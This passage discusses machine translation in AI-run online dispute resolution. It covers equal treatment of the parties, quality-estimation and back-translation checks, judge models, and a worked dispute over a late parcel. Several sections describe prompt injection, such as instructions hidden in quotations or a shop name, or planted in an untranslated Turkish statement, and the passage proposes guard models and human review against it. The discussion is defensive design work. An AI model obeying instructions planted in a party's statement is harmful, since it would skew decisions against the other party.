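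California courts began using machine translation before rules for it were in place. At least 32 of the state's county courts used it at counters and self-help centres at some time between about 2020 and 2026, according to Language Access Advocates. The program produced sentences such as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and turned DUI (drunk driving) into IUD (a contraceptive). The advocates work on behalf of people with limited English, and their list of the worst examples can't show how often the program failed. Orange County's court has had better results with a commercial translator that it adapted to legal vocabulary in Spanish and Vietnamese, with certified translators checking the output. The State Justice Institute, which funds projects in state courts, says this approach improved accuracy and cut costs.

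None of these rules on machine translation covers a private online dispute service or an AI arbitrator, so only more general duties apply. If the service settles consumer disputes under the EU directive of 2025, it must disclose automated decision-making and allow a review by a person. If it issues arbitral awards where the Model Law applies, it must treat the parties equally. Neither duty sets a standard for the accuracy of a translation or determines whether the seller may see it. This gap matters because these services are the most likely to rely on translation that nobody checks. Ohio can require a human interpreter for a trial, but hiring one for every dispute over a late parcel would cost a marketplace more than the parcels are worth.

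### Equal treatment or a privilege

One view is that equal treatment requires a common language. If the weighing model scores Turkish more generously than English, reading each party in their own language gives the one writing in Turkish an unearned advantage. Translating both statements into English applies the same standard to both, and everybody can know the rule in advance. A decision-maker also has to work in some language. Judges at the Court of Justice, for example, need a language they all speak because they deliberate in secret without interpreters.

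That last reason is weaker for a machine. A model that reads Turkish as well as English doesn't need the submissions in a common language to weigh them, so a platform that uses such a model can't defend translation as a necessity. It would have to show that translation makes the scores fairer. The practical argument still holds for a small model that reads Turkish badly.

The opposing view is that a common language is a privilege for those who already write in it. The buyer pays nothing, waits for nothing, and speaks for herself. The seller has to trust a translator he can't check, or spend years learning English. Calling this equal treatment because the model reads English from both sides overlooks what each had to do to get there. France made an argument of this kind in court. It brought two claims against the European Commission over recruitment rounds in 2022 and 2023 in which candidates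 could take certain tests only in English, Mediapart reports, and called this discrimination against people who don't speak it. Every candidate sat the same test, and France's complaint was that the same test was not equally hard for all of them. (France has been less troubled by the Court of Justice deliberating in French.)

An employer can at least answer that the job requires English, but the marketplace can't. It invited a Turkish seller to trade with an Irish buyer and earns money when he does, and his English has nothing to do with whether he posted the coat on time.

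Supporters of a common language are mostly concerned with scores, and critics mostly with control and burden, so both can be right about the same platform. The dispute about scores can be tested by swapping the parties' languages. If the swap didn't change who won, critics would have to drop the claim that Turkish writers lose more often. They could still object about control and burden, because the seller would still be the only party whose own words the model never reads.

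The platform could easily treat the parties equally by translating both statements into French. In the illustration, the buyer would then also lose 0.20 points, assuming her translation were no better than his, and the parties would tie at 3.20. But the seller's statement would be no more accurate than before, the buyer's would be less accurate, and more disputes would end wrongly for both parties. Hardly anyone would choose this, which suggests that people want the seller to get a better hearing, not just equal treatment.

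## Checking the translation and treating the parties alike

A platform that translates only the seller's statement can check the English translation before the model weighs it, check the verdict afterwards, and change how it handles the buyer's statement. Each safeguard misses some mistakes, and a determined party can exploit most of the safeguards.

### Fixed details

A simple program can compare the details that translation should never change. It extracts the names, dates, amounts, tracking numbers and quotations from the Turkish, looks for the same items in the English, and stops the translation if one is missing or different. It will detect an error if the seller handed over the parcel on the second day and the English has the twelfth, but it won't detect a missing "not" or two correct dates attached to the wrong events.

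*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested this kind of check on farm machinery manuals with errors planted in the translations. The check caught the changed numbers and units but also flagged harmless differences, such as a space in a large number where English uses a comma. Requiring an exact copy would also carry the full stop in the Turkish figure 1.250 lira (1,250 in English) into the translation, so the program should convert both figures to a standard form before comparing them.

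A rule that copies quotations exactly also lets a party send the model an instruction word for word, by putting it inside quotation marks or using it as the name of his shop. The system should therefore screen quotations like the rest of the statement and give the weighing model a translation beside them.

### Quality estimation

*Quality estimation* scores a translation without comparing it to a correct one. A model reads the Turkish and the English and gives a number for how well they match. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) writes the decision to accept a translation as

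$$\hat{Q}(x,\hat{y}) = \mathbb{I}\left[q(x,\hat{y}) \ge \gamma_d\right]$$

where $x$ is the original, $\hat{y}$ the translation, $q$ the score and $\gamma_d$ the cut-off for one direction, such as Turkish to English. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't.

Each direction needs its own cut-off because the same score can mean different things in different languages. *IndicQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores with human ratings in nine language pairs, eight of them involving a South Asian language. In the table, the middle column shows how well each model ranked translations within a language pair. The last column shows how closely its average scores rose and fell with the human averages across pairs. In both columns, 1 is perfect agreement.

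| Model | Ranking within a pair | Agreement across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-DA | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.50 | 0.61 |

CometKiwi-XL was the best at ranking translations within a language pair but the worst at comparing language pairs with each other. Its negative figure for comparing pairs is uncertain because it rests on nine points and rose to +0.12 on a larger set of texts. Still, a platform that used this model with the same cut-off for every language pair could hold back good Amharic translations while accepting bad Turkish ones.

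GPT-5.5 did well on both measures. The strongest prompted language models no longer seem weaker at this task than models trained for it, although two papers from early 2026, *Beyond Scalar Scores* and *Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios*, describe prompted models as generally weaker.

A single score is unreliable for catching small errors that could decide a case. A long statement can be translated very well except for one missing "not", and Oksanen cites a test in which even a strong quality model missed removed negations. Scores are better for choosing which statements a person should read. Automatic repair is not yet a good substitute for that person. In three of the four language pairs where Kanojia and colleagues tried it, the unedited translation beat every repaired version. A party who wants to delay a case could also write garbled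 Turkish so that the statement gets a low score and is queued for review.

### Asking the same questions of both texts

A translation is suspect if it gives a different answer from the original to the same question. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, built a system on this idea. It lists the facts in a sentence, drops any that the sentence contradicts, and writes about three questions on the rest. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the translation after another system has translated it back. The score is the average similarity of the answers:

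$$\text{AskQE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(A_{\text{src},i},\, A_{\text{bt},i})$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $A_{\text{src}}$ is the answer from the original, $A_{\text{bt}}$ is the answer from the back-translation, and $D$ is the similarity between the two answers. In the coat dispute, the questions might cover when the seller handed over the parcel and who held it afterwards. Unlike a single score, a mismatch shows him where the problem is.

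Decisions based on AskQE matched professional translators' judgement 75.8% of the time on medical texts in which the translators had marked the errors. Decisions based on directly comparing the original with its back-translation matched 68.9% of the time, and those based on xCOMET 63.8%. The average AskQE score was only slightly higher for translations with no real errors (0.74) than for those with critical errors (0.69), so the mismatched answers are more useful than the overall score.

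Ki and colleagues report that AskQE has trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Dropping "as far as I know" is a similar change. A platform could add fixed questions about how the seller knows each fact, whether he accepts blame and whether his offer is final. Nobody has tested this, and all the AskQE experiments used translations out of English. Fixed questions would also be harder to manipulate, because a model that writes questions from the seller's text might follow an instruction planted there to avoid awkward ones.

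### Letting the party check a back-translation

The seller can't read the English, but the platform can translate it back into Turkish and ask him to confirm or correct it. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested how well people use such help. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish to decide whether Spanish translations of Covid-19 advice were safe to share. Half of the 20 translations were bad.

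| Help that participants received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% |

The difference between the top two could be chance. With most kinds of help, including both of these, participants were better at approving good translations than at spotting bad ones, although a safeguard mainly needs to catch the bad ones. Earlier results are also mixed. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) cites an experiment in which back-translations raised people's trust without helping them identify poor translations. But in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), doctors who checked Chinese versions of hospital instructions caught critical errors more effectively with back-translations than with quality scores.

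A back-translation can look right even when the translation is wrong, because the two systems can make matching mistakes. Suppose a seller writes *kusura bakmayın*, an everyday Turkish apology, and the translator turns it into "please forgive my fault". The back-translator could render that as *kusurumu bağışlayın*, another ordinary courtesy. The seller would approve it without learning that the English reads as an admission of fault.

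The back-translator can also repair a mistake by choosing the more likely wording. If the English has lost "apparently" and reads "The parcel was delivered", the system still has to choose a Turkish verb ending, and it may choose *edilmiş*, which restores the hearsay. If the English was accurate but the system chooses *edildi*, an honest seller will object to a correct translation.

Oksanen measured how often errors disappear when a translation is translated back into English. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in manuals in 24 languages, one per passage, and had a small open model translate the passages back into English, both before and after it was trained on similar manuals. Oksanen also trained the same model to read both versions of a passage and report any difference. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that were still visible after translation back into English, and the percentage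 that the model reported when it compared the two versions.

| Planted error | Back-translation, before training | Back-translation, after training | Trained direct checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94 | 30 | 96 |
| Negation removed | 85 | 66 | 98 |
| Unit changed | 100 | 88 | 62 |
| All six types | 81 | 65 | 91 |

Each English sentence appeared in the training data with translations from about 20 languages, so the model learned to produce the familiar English even when the passage it was translating differed. At the same time, its score on a standard quality measure rose from 80.0 to 84.9, and a platform that watched only that score would have seen an improvement. Marketplace statements are also full of stock phrases, so a back-translator trained on old cases could hide errors in the same way. A general translator from another developer would be safer.

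The direct checker avoids back-translation, but it found only 19% of the errors before training. After training, it raised alarms on 3.4% of the unaltered passages, and most of the alarms Oksanen checked in Finnish were false.

Back-translation can also help a platform decide which translations a person should review. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), reviewing the riskiest fifth of 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, would have caught 67.1% of the major errors. Only 23.2% of the translations in that fifth had a major error. The sample had an unusually large share of risky passages, and a simpler score did almost as well.

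### A protocol from the guard study

Demirkiran and Ernstberger combined several of these checks in their procedure for translating requests to AI agents without changing what was requested.

1. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote up to three versions of each translation. A program took the first that kept quoted text, web addresses, bank details, dates, times and amounts, stayed within a length limit, and added no words granting permission. The rules also barred added urgency and any widening of the task.
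2. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether a competent assistant would do exactly the same things after reading either version. They looked for anything missing, added or changed. Claude worked from its own back-translation.
3. A person read every German, French and Turkish translation. Nobody on the team read Swahili or Amharic, so they fixed a rule in advance: accept a translation if both judges approved it, and otherwise repair it from the back-translation or reject it.

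The reader repaired only one of the German, French and Turkish translations, a Turkish sentence that had lost a possessive. The Swahili translations needed no repairs, but four of the 58 Amharic ones did. Three had weakened a superlative, for example by changing "highest-rated" to "highly rated". The fourth had changed "both lunch and dinner" to "lunch or dinner". The same mistake in a settlement could turn an offer of a discount and free return postage into a choice between them.

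In a dispute, the translator should also be forbidden to add certainty, admissions or offers. One judge came from the same developer as the translator, so the two may share blind spots, and nobody could find an Amharic error that both judges had missed. The requests were also short and honest, but a party's statement may be long and dishonest. Paying somebody to read every Turkish statement would be expensive for a dispute over a coat, but a platform could have a person read the statements that either judge questions and a random sample of the rest.

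### Weighing the case twice

The platform can also have the model weigh the case twice, once with the seller's Turkish and once with the English translation, and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. This catches translation errors large enough to change the result, as well as verdicts that depend on the language. It misses any mistake that the model makes both times. If verdicts changed with the language as often as they did on exam answers, a person would have to settle about 220 of every 10,000 disputes with GPT-6.1 and 1,430 with Qwen3.8-27B. The actual numbers may be higher, because disputes leave more room for disagreement than exams.

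Translating the case into several languages and taking a majority vote of the model's answers would be cheaper. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tried this with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, which judged whether answers were correct. Half of them were, so guessing would score 50%. Voting cut accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0% on questions about cause and effect, and from 67.0% to 50.4% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. On the other four tests, it raised accuracy by about one point. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote, so the drops suggest that the model made the same mistakes across languages or that the voting procedure was flawed.

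Fu and Lu also used the disagreements to improve accuracy. They showed the model its verdicts in different languages, with its reasons for each, and had it judge again for up to three rounds. Accuracy on those two tests rose to 63.4% and 72.9%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by two or three points on the tests they took. In the first round, Qwen changed about 6% of its verdicts where those in different languages mostly agreed and about 18% where they didn't. When Fu and Lu allowed more than three rounds, the verdicts became still more consistent but less accurate, so a platform can't treat agreement between languages as proof that a verdict is right.

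Fu and Lu also found that verdicts in several languages included the right one more often than verdicts from several attempts in a single language. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, when two yes-or-no verdicts differ, one must be right, so the result mainly reflects how often verdicts differ between languages. It doesn't show that anyone could tell which verdict to believe.

If the weighing model reads the original, an instruction planted in the Turkish text reaches it intact, which translation was meant to prevent. Double reading limits the damage if the Turkish reading can send a case to a person but never decide it. An instruction that works only in Turkish can then only get the seller a human reader. The seller could still write an ambiguous statement on purpose, hoping that a person will be kinder to him or that the buyer will get tired of waiting.

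### Handling both statements alike

Even if the seller's translation is checked, the model still reads the buyer's statement in her original English. Translating her statement into Turkish and back would let the model compare two translated texts, but hers would have been translated twice and his once, so hers would probably contain more errors. Having a model reword her statement in plain English would cost less and could break an attack that depends on exact wording. But it would not expose her to the mistakes that translation from Turkish causes, so the parties would be treated similarly but not equally.

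If both parties' statements are translated into a third language, each is translated once. The platform then has to pay for two translations and two sets of checks, and neither party can read the text the model weighs. One translation may still have more errors than the other. For example, a system translating English and Turkish statements into French has probably been trained on far more English-French text than Turkish-French text.

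The platform could instead attach the Turkish original and add notes on ambiguous phrases. For example, it could note beside "The parcel was delivered" that the Turkish verb marks hearsay or inference. This preserves the most meaning, but somebody has to write the notes, and including the original brings back the risk of a planted instruction.

A compromise is to leave out the original and annotate the translation with labels from a fixed list, such as "reported, not witnessed", "conventional apology" and "final offer". These labels can't carry the seller's own wording to the model, but any nuance outside the list is lost. A seller who learned the labels could put every awkward claim in the hearsay form so that he could disown it later. The buyer's statement needs the same labels, or only the seller's doubts will stand out.

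### The late delivery, from filing to proposal

Suppose the marketplace uses fixed-detail checks, two judge models, labels, confirmation by the parties and a double reading. The seller files his statement in Turkish, and the platform stores an exact copy. A guard model screens the Turkish, a dedicated system translates it, and the guard model then screens the English. The dates and the tracking number match in both versions. One judge model flags that the translation has turned his apology into an admission of fault, so the system retranslates it as "Sorry about the delay", which the platform labels a conventional apology.

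The seller then sees a back-translation from a different company's system, along with a few questions in Turkish and the answers taken from the English version: when he handed over the parcel, how he knows about customs, and whether he accepts blame. He has one day to correct the translation. The buyer has the same one-day period to correct a plain-English rewording of her statement. Neither has seen the other's account, so they can't adjust their stories to fit it.

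The model weighs the two English texts, then repeats the assessment with the seller's submission in the original Turkish. Both assessments favour a partial refund. The platform translates the proposal into Turkish, runs the same checks on the translation and sends the proposal to both parties.

The buyer replies with a carrier's record showing that the parcel reached the depot on the ninth day. The seller then objects to the translation, saying he meant that he had packed the coat on the second day, not that he had handed it over. But he wrote *kargoya verdim*, Turkish for "I gave it to the carrier", so the translation is correct.

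The platform sends that one sentence to a human translator who doesn't know who objected or what depends on the answer. The new translation matches the old one, so the old one stands. The seller can add to his first account but can't replace it, so the platform files his explanation as a new statement with its own date, and the buyer can answer it.

The seller's earlier approval shouldn't settle the matter by itself. In the Spanish experiment, people who had a back-translation still got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong, and a back-translation can hide the error an honest seller needs to find. A fee for failed objections would discourage tactical ones, but it would also deter honest sellers who can't risk the money. One free check for each party, limited to a few disputed sentences, would be fairer and take a translator only minutes. The buyer needs the right to a check too, because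 a mistake that improves the seller's statement harms her, and she can't read the Turkish to find it.
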